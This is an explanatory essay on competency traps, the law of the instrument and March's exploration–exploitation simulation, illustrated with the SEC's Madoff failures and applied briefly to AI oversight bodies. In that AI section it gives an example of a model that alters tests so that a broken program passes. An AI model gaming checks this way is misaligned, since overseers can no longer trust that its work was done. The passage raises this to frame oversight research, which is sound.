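# Competency traps and the law of the instrument: how organizations keep to what they do well, and what this means for AI oversight

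## What are a competency trap and the law of the instrument?

A competency trap occurs when an organization keeps using an inferior method because long practice has made it yield better results than a superior method the organization has hardly tried. The law of the instrument is the tendency to frame a problem to suit the tool or skill one already has. In both cases, existing skill gets in the way of something better. The first term comes from research on how organizations learn, and the second from the philosophy of science.

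The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, had this kind of trouble with the financier Bernard Madoff. For years Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* lists at least six complaints about him. In the sixth, sent in December 2006, a "concerned citizen" warned of "a scandal of major proportion". According to Cooley's *Inspector General Concludes Madoff Investigation Bungled and Bungled and Bungled and Bungled*, a law firm's summary of the findings, the SEC responded to the complaints with two investigations and three examinations but never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party. One team looked for front-running, which means trading ahead of a client's order to profit from the price change the order will cause. The supervisor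 explained that front-running "was the area of expertise for my crew".

However, Hedgeweek reported that an SEC supervisor described the issues in a hedge fund manager's complaint as "indicative of a Ponzi scheme". The Inspector General's expert concluded that a properly staffed examination with basic third-party checks would have uncovered the fraud. Misplaced expertise was only part of the problem. Some of the teams were inexperienced, and PBS's *Madoff Report Highlights SEC Lapses in Detecting Fraud* reports that two offices ran identical examinations without knowing of each other. Disorganization could account for much of the failure, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the pattern than as proof of it.

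### Routines, targets and search

In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) base the theory behind the competency trap on three observations from earlier research. People in organizations mostly match a procedure to a situation and seldom calculate the consequences of each choice. These procedures reflect past experience more than forecasts. Organizations judge results against targets.

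Levitt and March call such a procedure a "routine", a term they use broadly to cover rules, strategies and technologies, as well as the shared beliefs that support or contradict them. An examination for front-running is a routine, and so is an office's shared belief about which frauds a firm like Madoff's might commit. Routines outlast the people who carry them out. Recruits learn them through training and imitation, without living through the events that led the office to adopt them, so they may have no way to tell when those events have stopped being a good guide.

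An aspiration level is the target an organization uses to judge whether a result is a success or a failure. Levitt and March observed that organizations distinguish success from failure more sharply than middling success from great success. Targets also change over time, and most theorists assume that they follow past results, for instance as a moving average. Organizations sometimes change what they measure as well.

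An organization's targets govern how hard it looks for alternatives. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) summarizes a tradition which holds that an organization searches little while its best known option is somewhat above the target, and searches more when that option falls below it. An inspectorate that meets its yearly target therefore has little reason to ask whether another method would find more. This is true however much more the other method would find, because nobody has measured the difference.

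The standard terms for this choice also come from March's paper. *Exploitation* is using and refining what an organization already knows how to do, which includes production, efficiency and execution. *Exploration* is searching for and trying things it does not yet know how to do, and March's examples include experimentation, risk taking and play. For the SEC team, improving the front-running examination would have been exploitation, and learning to establish whether a firm's trades had taken place at all would have been exploration.

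An organization needs both to explore new ideas and to exploit what it already does well, but the two compete for the same money and time. An organization that only explores spends money and time on experiments but gets few of the benefits. March described it as having "too many undeveloped new ideas and too little distinctive competence". If it only exploits, it settles into an arrangement that is stable but worse than it could be. Managers make some of these choices openly, when they set a budget, but they make many others without noticing, through the way they set targets, reward staff or allow for spare capacity.

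### The trap itself

In simple accounts of learning by trial and error, an organization tries several fixed routines, sees which does best and keeps it. Levitt and March objected that the routines change while the organization is choosing among them. In their example, staff learn which office software to use while also becoming better at the software they are using. The results then depend on both how good each system could be and how well the staff know it.

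In the 1988 definition, a competency trap can occur when good results with an inferior procedure lead an organization to build up experience with it, "keeping experience with a superior procedure inadequate to make it rewarding to use". Suppose inspectors catch six in ten faults with a test they have used for years. On their first attempts with a new test they catch four in ten, though they would catch eight in ten after a year's practice. Inspectors who go back to the old test are reading their results correctly. But practice improves their results with the old test, which encourages them to keep using it, so they may never practise the new test for long enough to benefit from it.

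The definition is stricter than the everyday use of the phrase. First, a superior procedure has to exist. Levitt and March regarded concentrating on a practised routine as an advantage when that routine is also the best available, and most specialization is presumably of this harmless kind. Second, lack of experience has to be what keeps the organization from using the superior procedure. If the new test would do badly even after years of practice, or if the law forbids it, the organization may be stuck, but it is not in a competency trap. A competency trap is hard for an outsider to diagnose, because they have to estimate how well the neglected method would work after practice that nobody has had.

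Levitt and March supplied the term but described such traps as already well known, citing work from the 1970s on new technologies and procedures. March credited a 1985 paper by Scott Herriott, Daniel Levinthal and himself with the point that competence in an inferior activity can shut out a superior one. *The Myopia of Learning* (Levinthal and March, 1993) gives a fuller treatment and also calls the competency trap a "success trap", in which exploitation drives out exploration because the returns from exploitation are more certain and arrive sooner.

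Levinthal and March also described an opposite cycle, the failure trap, in which an organization adopts a new approach, sees it fail, replaces it with another, and keeps repeating this. They gave three reasons: most new ideas are bad, even good ones perform poorly until people have had practice with them, and aspirations fall more slowly than they rise, so early results keep looking like failure. The second reason also contributes to the success trap. Because a new routine performs poorly at first, an organization can make the mistake of never trying it or of dropping it before it improves.

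All three papers are works of theory and review. The 1988 article surveys other people's research, the 1991 paper reports simulations of two simple models, and the 1993 paper argues from the existing literature and occasional cases. One such case is Ford, which drove down the cost of its Model T and then had to close its factory for a considerable time to switch to the Model A. The researchers did not, in any of these papers, follow an organization into a competency trap and measure what it lost. The papers give good reason to think that the mechanism is possible, but much less reason to hold any particular view of how common it is.

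### The boy with the hammer

The law of the instrument is about 25 years older than the competency trap. The American philosopher Abraham Kaplan stated it in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), a book on method in the behavioural sciences. Kaplan wrote that a small boy with a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding", and that scientists likewise formulate problems so that the solution calls for techniques in which they are skilled. *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (Marshall, 2011) transcribes the passage at length.

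In Kaplan's example, psychologists are asked to select trainee pilots. One will hold in-depth interviews. Another will use projective tests, in which candidates reveal themselves by interpreting vague images or phrases, and a third will run statistics on questionnaires. A fourth will call the matter "practical" and beyond a science that still cannot fully predict how a rat will behave in a maze. Each turns the same request into the problem they were trained to solve.

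Kaplan called the law "by no means wholly pernicious". Borrowing from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, he asked what else a man with an idea should do except ride it as hard as he can and let others restrain him. He objected that devotees of one technique deny the name of science to the rest. He also made a point close to the later theory of organizations, that training always brings a certain "trained incapacity", since the better we know how to do a thing, "the harder it is to learn to do it differently". He suggested that children pick up a foreign language with less of an accent than adults because they know their own language less well.

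That phrase was itself borrowed. *Trained Incapacity*, an essay on the economist Thorstein Veblen and the critic Kenneth Burke, connects it with Veblen's view that businessmen, through the habit of valuing everything in money, acquire "a trained inability" to see anything else in what they do. Kaplan meant that an old skill makes a new one harder to acquire. A competency trap doesn't require this difficulty, because people who would learn the new method quickly can still be trapped if the old one works well enough to keep them from starting.

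The version with a nail came later, in the psychologist Abraham Maslow's *The Psychology of Science* (1966). Maslow recalled an automatic car wash that cleaned cars beautifully but treated anything else that entered it as another car. He went on to say that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted "to treat everything as if it were a nail". Quote Investigator checked both passages on paper, at page 28 of Kaplan's book and pages 15 and 16 of Maslow's, for *Mark Twain?*, an article that traces the saying through print.

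Neither man was the first to use the image. A London weekly, *Once a Week*, warned in 1868 that a boy with a hammer and chisel will hack at the doorposts until someone teaches him better. Kaplan had used his line in a banquet speech in February 1962, and the psychologist Silvan Tomkins wrote of hammers and nails in 1963. No evidence supports the popular attribution to Mark Twain. By 1967 Lee Loevinger, a commissioner at the US Federal Communications Commission, had applied the saying to government, joking that "if there is a government agency, this proves something needs regulating". He worried that agencies would regulate too much. Kaplan's own reading is more troubling for an inspectorate, because it implies that an agency can correctly sense that something needs attention but misidentify the problem.

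### Seeing the problem and being paid to solve it

The law of the instrument is about how people see a problem, while the competency trap is about the results they get from different tools, so it can hold even an organization that sees its problem clearly. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that a trusted adviser explains to the organization what its problem really is. If framing was the only difficulty, the organization switches to another tool. If it is in a competency trap, it agrees with the adviser and tries the other tool, but gets worse results than before and goes back to the old one. It may not even try the other tool, because it expects a bad year if it does.

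By this standard the Madoff affair looks more like a failure of framing, or of ordinary care, than a trap. Asking a third party to confirm that trades took place is a basic step, and the Inspector General's expert did not think it required years of practice. The supervisor's remark about expertise is some evidence of a trap, since it suggests that the team chose its subject based on what it was good at. To establish that there was a trap, we would also need to know how the SEC rewarded its examiners and what happened to those who tried something unfamiliar.

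Each condition can feed the other. If staff read every new problem as a case for the old routine, that routine gets all the practice, and the better one stays as unrewarding as it was at first. Failure ought to interrupt this, because a result below target sets off a search. But Levitt and March noted that the advocates of a policy tend to take its failures as a sign that people have not pursued it vigorously enough. The advocates then call for more of the old routine, and the office gets still better at it.

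Skill also influences perception. Levinthal and March described how firms split into departments and then treat poor overall performance as a problem of cutting costs or of raising revenue, depending on how they have divided themselves up. They also pointed out that people come to prefer the technologies they are good at, and so become less likely to ask whether to use them at all. "Problems that are not seen do not exist," they wrote, but they immediately added that the problems may only appear later, when some will have become severe and others will no longer matter. An organization that is in a competency trap and also subject to the law of the instrument is hard to help, because describing the problem correctly does not make the new method worthwhile, and a budget for practising the new method may go unspent if nobody sees a use for it.

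### The question about AI

Applying the theory to artificial intelligence requires three more terms. *Misuse* is harm that a person causes using an AI system, such as when a criminal has a model write code for a break-in. *Misalignment* occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or uses methods, that its developers and users did not intend. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. An *AI oversight body* is a public institute, regulator or independent evaluator that examines advanced AI models.

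Testing for misuse means measuring how much a model could help an attacker and how easily someone can get around its safeguards. Looking for misalignment requires different methods. One hypothesis is that an oversight body could become so good at testing for misuse that it fails to learn how to look for misalignment. Other explanations for such a failure include a shortage of specialists, the limits of the body's legal mandate, and the possibility that nobody yet has a method for detecting misalignment that is worth practicing.

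## How does getting better at one routine shut out a better one?

As staff use a routine, they get better at it and it produces better results, so they choose it more often and get still more practice. Levinthal and March described this as positive feedback between experience and competence. It can happen even when staff are sensible and hardworking. An office can handle only so many cases in a year, so each case handled with the familiar routine is one fewer chance to practice another.

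Budgets, like skill, can drive the loop. Kim's conference paper *Why Successful Companies Fail*, which simulates firms facing a sudden change in their market, describes managers who fund whatever has performed well. The funding improves performance, which confirms the managers' view of where the money should go. One of Kim's cases is Digital Equipment Corporation, which prospered by designing and selling minicomputers and was slow to respond when personal computers arrived. Another is Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023 after buying long-term bonds before interest rates rose. The bank fits the theory less well, since a bad bet on interest rates would explain the collapse even if there was no better routine for the bank to practise.

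### From use to skill

Researchers have measured the first link in the loop, from use to skill, for a long time. Levitt and March trace the work to studies of aircraft factories in the 1930s and the Second World War, which found that the labour cost of an airframe fell as the total number the factory had built went up. The pattern was roughly

C_n = C_1 · n^(−a)

where C_1 is the labour cost of the first airframe, C_n is the cost of the nth, and a is a constant that sets how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of the total cuts the cost by the same proportion. If a is 0.32, that proportion is about a fifth, so the second airframe costs 80 per cent as much as the first, the fourth 64 per cent and the eighth 51 per cent. To save another fifth after the hundredth airframe, the factory has to build a hundred more. Beginners therefore improve quickly and veterans slowly, which ought to favour a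 new routine, provided that the organization stays with it through the expensive early units.

The same curve fits production costs reasonably well for many products, firms and countries, though the rate of learning varies considerably. According to Levitt and March, most studies find that the running total of units produced matters more than the scale of production, changes in technology, the experience of individual workers or the passage of time. But a factory can become very efficient at building an aircraft that it should have stopped building. Levinthal and March warned that such studies do not generally show how the improvement comes about, and do not show that it leads to the best practice.

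The last link, from payoff back to use, is trial and error. An organization becomes more likely to use a routine after meeting a target with it, and less likely after missing one. But as with the office software, the organization is still improving at its routines while it chooses among them, which Levinthal and March call nested learning. An army learns which technology to adopt while learning to operate several, and a person learns whether to think like an economist while learning how to do it. In such cases, the evidence for the larger choice comes from performance in the smaller tasks. Someone with three years of economics and a week of anthropology will find that economics explains more, but will have no good way to tell how much of the difference is due to the extra training.

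### A worked example

The following example is invented, and the numbers have no source beyond the arithmetic. An inspection office can use either of two routines, A or B. The payoff from a routine, which might be the number of faults it finds in a month, depends on its potential and on how many times the office has already used it:

payoff = potential × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8^n)

Here n is the number of earlier uses. With no practice, a routine yields 30 per cent of its potential, and each use closes a fifth of the remaining gap between its yield and its potential. Routine A, the old one, has a potential of 60. The office has used it ten times, so it already yields more than nine tenths of its potential. Routine B, the new one, has a potential of 100 and no earlier uses.

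| Use from now on | Payoff of A | Payoff of B | Running total of A | Running total of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.5 | 30.0 | 55.5 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 56.4 | 44.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 3 | 57.1 | 55.2 | 169.0 | 129.2 |
| 4 | 57.7 | 64.2 | 226.7 | 193.4 |
| 5 | 58.2 | 71.3 | 284.8 | 264.7 |
| 6 | 58.5 | 77.1 | 343.4 | 341.8 |
| 7 | 58.8 | 81.6 | 402.2 | 423.4 |

Each column shows what the office would get if it used only that routine. B yields more than A from the fourth use onward, and its running total overtakes A's on the seventh.

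Suppose the office tries B for three uses. B finds 129 faults where A would have found 169, so the office rejects it. A more careful reviewer might look only at the third use, because staff were still learning before then, but B finds fewer faults there too, 55.2 against 57.1. The office has read its results correctly, yet it has rejected a routine with two thirds more potential than the one it keeps. B would have found more faults than A on the fourth use.

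The running totals matter to whoever is accountable for them. A manager who switches to B and leaves after six uses hands over a slightly worse record than if they had not switched, and the successor gets the benefit. Levinthal and March similarly argued that decision makers who change jobs quickly give little weight to distant and uncertain returns.

### When does a trap form?

In the example, B would need a potential of about 185, more than three times that of A, to outperform A on its first use. The smaller B's advantage, the longer it takes to appear. With a potential of 150, B would outperform A on the second use and its total would be ahead on the third, so B would pass a three-use trial. With a potential of 70, it would not outperform A until the eighth use, and its total would not catch up until the 23rd. Levitt and March accordingly thought an existing routine was unlikely to survive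 a new one with substantially greater potential. Traps should therefore be most common where the better routine is only moderately better, but a moderate loss on every case can still add up to a large one over many years.

Levitt and March, citing a 1985 paper by Herriott, Levinthal and March, report that fast learning within a new routine lowers the risk of a trap, while fast learning among alternative routines raises it. Routine B illustrates the first effect. If staff closed two fifths of the gap with each use of B instead of one fifth, B would outperform the old routine on its second use, and its total would be ahead by the fourth. If they closed only a tenth, B would not outperform the old routine until the sixth use, and then barely.

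Learning among routines means shifting work towards whichever one has been doing best, and an organization that does this quickly may be more exposed to the trap than one that does it slowly. A very fast office compares 55.5 with 30 after a single use and drops B. A slower office keeps sending some cases to B and may reach the fourth use before it decides. But it would be just as slow to drop a new routine that really was worse.

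The order in which an organization meets routines also matters. If the office had met A and B on the same day, with no practice in either, B would have yielded 30 and A only 18. Two earlier uses of A reverse the result by raising its yield to 33. Levitt and March thought competency traps were most likely to do damage when newer routines are better than older ones, as they tend to be in a developing technology, because the organization always meets the better routine after it has become good at another. They also argued that traps turn almost chance actions into lasting arrangements. Their examples are the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine, though their article asserts this without trying to demonstrate it. If they are right, we can't infer that a method won on its merits just because everyone uses it.

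The length of a trial is the condition that an organization can most easily choose. In this example, three uses are too few and seven are enough, but the office does not know that beforehand because it sees only the payoffs, not B's potential. It can discover that potential only by practising B for long enough that it has more or less found out already whether B is better.

### Learning in one place instead of another

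The example treats the office as one learner, but real organizations learn in many places at once. Levinthal and March argued that learning in one place tends to replace learning in another. They compared this to two drivers on a collision course. If one driver reacts first, the other doesn't need to. The effect then grows because the part of the organization that adapts gets practice at it, leaving the others further behind.

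This happens between levels of an organization. If junior staff deal with each customer complaint as it comes in, their managers feel less pressure to ask why customers keep complaining. Levinthal and March imagined a defence manufacturer whose home market is shrinking. Its sales staff respond well by finding buyers abroad for the same weapons, so the firm puts off asking whether it should make something else. In their legal example, when courts and law enforcement agencies adapt an old statute to new circumstances, the legislature has less reason to rewrite it.

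Refining a technology also substitutes for recognizing a better one, because either will remove the immediate disappointment and refinement usually does so sooner. In the invented office, a clever inspector who works out how to find 65 faults a month with A would be doing useful work, but would also delay the point at which B looks worth adopting.

Organizations can make the same substitution without improving anything. An office that falls short of its target can search for a better method, but it can also lower the target or cut wasteful spending, and each of these narrows the gap between its target and its results. Levinthal and March noted that a rosy reading of poor results also makes the gap look smaller than it is, which reduces the search for something better. Substitution helps explain how a trap can last. Competent people keep making small repairs to an inferior routine, and its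 results stay just good enough that nobody has to act on its shortcomings.

### Three kinds of short sight

Levinthal and March called the drawbacks of this kind of learning "myopia" and distinguished three forms: organizations overlook distant times, distant places and failures.

Overlooking distant times means favouring the short run, as in the worked example. Levinthal and March also pointed out that skills take time to build, so an organization has to acquire some of them before it knows which ones it will need. If it waits until the need is clear, it may be too late to learn. Until conditions change, broader knowledge is harder to justify in a budget than knowledge with an obvious present use. Powerful organizations are especially exposed to this problem because they can make others adapt to them. They become skilled at influencing their surroundings but get little practice in responding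 to them.

Levinthal and March used "distant places" to mean the larger system to which an organization belongs. An organization that explores spends its own resources, while its discoveries tend to spread to everybody. Each organization may therefore do best by letting others experiment and copying what works, but if they all do this, there is nothing to copy. When a specialized firm fails to adapt and a newcomer replaces it, the economy benefits first from the old firm's efficiency and then from the new firm's ideas. A trap that ruins one firm can therefore be harmless or even useful to the system as a whole. This depends on replacement, though, and a public inspectorate seldom has a rival ready to take over its work.

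The third form of myopia, overlooking failures, matters most to anyone whose job is to prevent rare disasters. As people settle into work they are good at, they fail less often and come to expect the same success elsewhere. They tend to credit their successes to ability and blame their failures on luck. Organizations then promote those with the best records, some of whom were lucky, so people who underestimate risk end up deciding which risks to take.

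When a failure is very rare, experience can mislead almost everyone. Levinthal and March used the example of a major nuclear accident. Hardly anyone who works in nuclear safety will ever experience one, so most will come to overestimate their ability to prevent accidents. Similarly, most scientists never make a major discovery, so they become too pessimistic about their chances of making one.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of a hundred plants has a 1% chance of a serious accident every year. After twenty years, about 82 of them will have had none, and an estimate based on their own records would put the risk close to zero. The other 18 or so will have had at least one, which would put the yearly risk at 5% or more. The average over all the plants is about right, but no single plant's record gives the right answer, and most underestimate the risk. If the true risk were five times as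 high, about 36 of the hundred plants would still have a clean record, so twenty years without an accident is only weak evidence of safety.

Levinthal and March base this argument on probability, not on a survey of nuclear engineers, who know that accidents are rare and therefore study near misses, component failures and disasters elsewhere. The argument shows that an organization can't learn how good it is at preventing a rare event by counting the events it has had. The organization may also not get the usual warning, a result below target. An inspectorate with an inferior routine for catching a rare kind of fault will meet its target in nearly every year, as it would with a better routine.

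### Is the trap a mistake?

An organization can fall into a competency trap even if it looks far ahead and experiments a lot. Denrell and Le Mens (2020) showed this mathematically in *Revisiting the competency trap*. They considered a learner that has foresight and follows an optimal strategy for balancing exploration against exploitation. It chooses among alternatives with the same expected value. Some give good results at first and worse ones with practice, while others start badly and improve. Even this learner comes to prefer the alternatives that start well. Denrell and Le Mens found the same bias in learners that explore a great deal, and concluded that a wide range of selection systems, including optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers.

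They attribute the bias to an asymmetry in how errors get corrected. An office that overrates a new routine keeps using it and discovers the error from further results, but an office that underrates the routine stops using it and never sees the results that would correct the mistake. Over many offices and routines, the mistakes that survive are mostly underestimates. Denrell and March had named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after the idea that someone burnt by a stove will avoid it and so never find out that it has gone cold.

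Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives a small example in which the bias can be calculated. The payoffs of an activity vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of one. A learner tries the activity twice. If the average of the two results is positive, the learner tries it ten more times, and if not, only once more. The learner then averages all the results. On average, this estimate is −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7 per cent of learners underestimate the true average.

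The bias arises because a learner tries an activity less after bad early results, so fewer new results dilute them. A learner whose first two results average +1 adds ten more observations, which pull the expected final average down to one sixth. A learner whose first two results average −1 adds only one, which leaves the expected final average at minus two thirds. The two starts are equally likely, so on average learners underestimate the activity. Doing less of the activity is enough to produce the bias, even if the learner never abandons it. Nor does the learner have to reason badly, since a plain average would be unbiased if the number of trials did not depend on the early results. With enough further trials, the bias disappears.

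Denrell also asked whether a perfect reasoner would escape, meaning one who starts with accurate general expectations and updates them on new evidence using Bayes' rule. Such reasoners' beliefs are correct on average. But when they take more samples of what looks promising, and payoffs and prior expectations both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, more than half of them end up with a belief below the average they started from. A minority end up far enough above it to keep the overall average correct. The nuclear plants showed the reverse pattern, with a majority too confident and a minority too fearful.

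In Denrell's 2024 model, the activity is equally good however often the learner tries it. A routine that improves with practice is at a greater disadvantage, because its early results are poor even without bad luck. A sensible office will allow for that, but it still has to guess how far the routine will improve, and early results give little evidence of this. In the invented example, B yields 30 points on its first use, while a routine with a potential of only 50 would yield 15. With full practice the two would be 50 points apart, but at the start the gap is only 15, which a run of easy or difficult cases could hide.

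The same example shows when the office would be right not to try a new routine. This calculation is about our invented office and doesn't use Denrell and Le Mens's model. Suppose the office can't tell for certain whether a new routine is good, with a potential of 100, or bad, with a potential of 50, until it has used it three times. If the office has twenty uses ahead of it, a good routine will gain it about 476 faults over staying with A, and a bad one will lose it about 115 before it goes back. The trial is worthwhile if the office thinks the chance of a good routine is better than about one in five. With only ten uses ahead, the gain falls to about 108 while the loss stays near 113, so the chance has to be better than even. Most new ideas are bad, as Levinthal and March said. If only one in ten of the new routines offered to the office is good, it would be right to refuse each of them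 in both cases, even though it would miss the good one and never know.

On his web page, Denrell calls the 2020 result a rational "competency trap". It is rational in that an organization may end up with an inferior routine through decisions that were right given what it knew. If so, the outcome doesn't show that the managers were short-sighted, and telling them to think about the long term may change little. They lack information that only practice with the better routine would give them, and that practice doesn't seem worthwhile.

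Denrell and Le Mens compared alternatives with identical expected values, whereas the 1988 definition of a competency trap requires the neglected procedure to be superior. Their result establishes a bias against alternatives that improve late, but not that an optimal learner will pass up a much better routine. The larger the routine's advantage, the more a foresighted learner would be willing to give up to find out about it. Foresight can still help. In the worked example, an office that knew the curve and looked seven uses ahead would switch to B, while one that looked only three ahead would not. Some organizations also mistakenly treat the result of a short trial as a measurement of what a routine can do. The result for ideal learners is better read as the minimum bias, which remains even when every error of reasoning is removed.

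There is also evidence that people behave as the hot stove effect predicts. *Hot Stove Effect*, a web page that summarizes this research, describes a study by the finance researchers Dittmar and Duchin, which found that chief executives and finance chiefs who had worked at firms that went bankrupt or suffered other financial shocks later held less debt and invested less. The page also cites psychologists who found that people underestimate how trustworthy others are, because someone who wrongly distrusts strangers avoids them and never learns otherwise. These studies are about caution and trust rather than a skill that improves with practice, so they support the mechanism behind the 2020 result more than the result itself. The executives may also have learned something true about debt from watching a firm fail.

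Incentives can produce a competency trap even when nobody is misinformed. *Competency Trap, Optimal Contracts and Limited Liability* (Chapsal and Guéron, 2017), which is marked as very preliminary, cites a 1996 formal analysis of the trap by the economists Jovanovic and Nyarko. It describes the trapped agent as so skilled at one technology that he never switches to a better one. Chapsal and Guéron's own model has an employer and a worker. The worker sees a signal, usually correct, of which of two actions suits the situation. If the employer pays a flat wage, an experienced worker repeats his last action whatever the signal indicates, because repeating it takes less effort, while a junior with no habits follows the signal.

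Suppose one situation arises 60 per cent of the time and the signal is right 90 per cent of the time. By their formulas, the junior then chooses correctly in 90 per cent of cases and the experienced worker in about 52 per cent. The employer can correct this by paying more for success than for failure. The difference, measured by its value to the worker, has to be at least 1.4 times the value of the effort he saves by repeating what he did before. If the signal is right only 70 per cent of the time, the difference has to be at least 4.6 times that value. The less reliable the evidence that a new action is needed, the more the employer has to pay an experienced worker to act on it. Chapsal and Guéron found that for a wide range of values the employer does better to hire the junior, even though this gives up the benefits of experience.

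## What did March's 1991 simulation show, and has it held up?

March's simulation showed that an organization can get stuck with wrong beliefs because its members come to agree with each other too soon. The simulated members don't get better at anything through practice, so this is a different route to rigidity from the loop between use and skill. March modeled an organization that learns from its members while also teaching them what to think. An inspectorate, for example, uses a manual to teach recruits which faults to look for, and revises the manual when some inspectors turn out to know better. If recruits accept the manual too readily, they soon lose the differing beliefs that could have helped correct it.

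### How the model works

The model has a reality, 50 members and a "code". Reality consists of 30 independent facts, which March called dimensions, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The code is the organization's official view of those facts, expressed in its rules, norms and training. The code and each member have a value of +1, −1 or 0 for every fact, where 0 means no belief. The code starts at 0 on every fact. Each member starts with random values, about a third of them right, a third wrong and a third 0.

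Two kinds of learning take place in every period. In one, which March called socialization, members learn from the code. Wherever the code contains a belief that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability p1. A p1 of 0.9 describes an organization whose recruits adopt its beliefs almost at once.

The code, in turn, learns from the members who are right about more of the facts than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code about a fact, the code keeps its old view with probability

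(1 − p2)^k

where k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. The parameter p2 sets how fast the code learns, and a larger majority makes a change more likely.

Members never observe reality. They copy beliefs from the code, and the code is updated only with the beliefs of its better-informed members, mistakes included. This copying removes differences until all 50 members share the code's 30 beliefs, after which nothing changes. March measured how many of these final beliefs were right, averaging the results of 80 runs for each setting because chance affects each run.

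### One period with three facts

A smaller, invented organization shows how the copying works. It has four members and three facts, each with a true value of +1.

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Ana | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Ben | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Cora | −1 | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Dan | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 |

The code learns from Ana, Ben and Cora, who are each right about two facts, while the code is right about one. Dan has no influence, although he is right about fact 3. On fact 1, most of the group agree with the code, so it doesn't change. On fact 2, the code is blank and all three believe +1, so k is 3. If p2 is 0.5, the code has a 12.5 per cent chance of staying blank and otherwise adopts the right answer. On fact 3, Ana and Ben hold the same wrong belief as the code and outvote Cora, so the mistake remains.

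Meanwhile the members are learning from the code. Ana and Ben already agree with it wherever it has an answer. Cora and Dan disagree with it about facts 1 and 3, so adopting its answers would make them right about fact 1 and wrong about fact 3. If p1 is 0.9, there is an 81 per cent chance that both of them give up the right answer to fact 3 in this period. Nobody in the organization would then hold that answer, and since they learn only from each other, they could never get it back. If p1 is 0.1, the chance is 1 per cent.

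Cora's answer can still spread if she learns fact 1 from the code before she gives up her answer on fact 3. She would then have all three facts right. The code, with fact 2 now filled in, would have two right, as would Ana and Ben. Because Cora would be the only member with more right answers than the code, her answer on fact 3 would have a one-half chance of entering the code in the next period. Slow learning leaves more time for this to happen.

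### What March found

The final beliefs were most accurate when members learned slowly and the code learned fast. A member gains at first by learning quickly, because the code is right more often than the average member. But the code can learn only from people who differ from it, and fast learners soon stop differing. When members did learn fast, March found that the organization did better if the code learned slowly. Slow learners also take longer to reach agreement, but a measure of final accuracy doesn't include that delay.

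March then divided the members into fast learners, with a p1 of 0.9, and slow learners, with a p1 of 0.1. At any given average learning rate, the mixed group ended up with more accurate beliefs than a group whose members all learned at that rate. Before the beliefs settled, slow learners contributed more than their share of the improvement, and fast learners got more than their share of the benefit. An organization may therefore struggle to keep enough slow learners if people can choose how fast they learn, because nobody has an obvious reason to learn slowly.

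Turnover is another source of variety. March gave each member a fixed chance of leaving in every period and filled the vacancy with someone whose beliefs were random. Newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, so members' average accuracy fell. The effect on the code's accuracy after 20 periods depended on how fast members learned from the code. When they learned slowly, turnover made the code worse, since people left before the organization had made much use of what it knew. When they learned fast, moderate turnover made the code better, because most of what long-serving members knew was already in the code, while newcomers were occasionally right where it was wrong.

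Finally, March let reality change, giving each fact a 2 per cent chance of reversing in every period. Without turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell until it was no better than chance. By then everyone agreed, and they had no way in the model to learn that the facts had changed. At this rate of change, an organization that had every fact right when it stopped learning would be right about only 75 per cent of them after 17 periods, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

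Replacing a tenth of the members in each period prevented the collapse and kept the code moderately accurate. March pointed out that this depends on whom the organization hires. His recruits had random beliefs, and recruits whose beliefs already matched the code would have brought in much less variety. He also expected staff to resist turnover, because each does best with a secure job in an organization where others come and go.

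### Agreement without skill

In the practice loop, an organization keeps using an inferior method because its staff are good at it. The members in March's simulation have no skills and don't compare methods, and their mistakes last because nobody is left who disagrees. A longer trial helps if staff need practice with a new method, but not if nobody has considered that the old one might be wrong. In that case, the office needs someone who thinks differently, though such a person would be little help if the problem were that the better method took a year to learn.

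The simulation is therefore closer to the law of the instrument than to the competency trap. Recruits can learn from a manual what kind of problem to believe they are facing. If a department hires only one of the kinds of psychologist Kaplan describes, nobody in it will suggest another reading of a request.

March's paper contains a second model, about competition to finish first. Each organization's result is a random draw from a bell-shaped distribution with its own average and spread. Against a single rival, a higher average always improves the chance of winning and the spread makes no difference. As the number of rivals grows, the spread matters more, because the winner is likely to have an extreme result. Experience tends to make results more reliable as well as better on average, so it can reduce an organization's chance of coming first. But unreliable results also increase the risk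 of coming last, so an organization that needs to avoid last place benefits from reliability. A safety inspectorate is usually closer to this position, so under this model it has less reason to gamble than a firm in a crowded market.

### Can other researchers reproduce it?

The many citations of March's paper are poor evidence that its simulation holds up. In *Revisiting James March (1991)*, Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018) counted 3,949 journal articles that cited the paper between 1991 and 2016, but noted that, with few exceptions, scholars had not extended the simulation.

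Chanda, Ray and Mckelvey (2018), in *The Continuum Conception of Exploration and Exploitation*, list only 11 studies that reused all or part of the model. They rebuilt it from March's written description, ran each setting 10,000 times instead of March's 80, and reproduced his main patterns for socialization. Slow learners gave the most accurate code, especially when the code learned fast, and mixed groups did better than uniform ones.

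When they later obtained March's program, they found steps that his paper doesn't mention. They judged that these steps conflicted with the theory and left them out, which changed the numbers slightly. Chanda and Miller (2019), in *Replicating agent-based models: Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study*, examined such mismatches between March's text and his program. They recommend rebuilding a model from its description first and using the original program only to explain any differences. A researcher who only reruns the program may not notice that it departs from the text.

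### Is more exploration always better?

March argued that organizations need to balance exploration and exploitation. Chanda and colleagues objected that his results on socialization do not show this. In the model, a larger share of slow learners means more exploration, and the code's final accuracy kept rising as that share increased. To support balance, the results would have to show accuracy falling once exploration passed some point.

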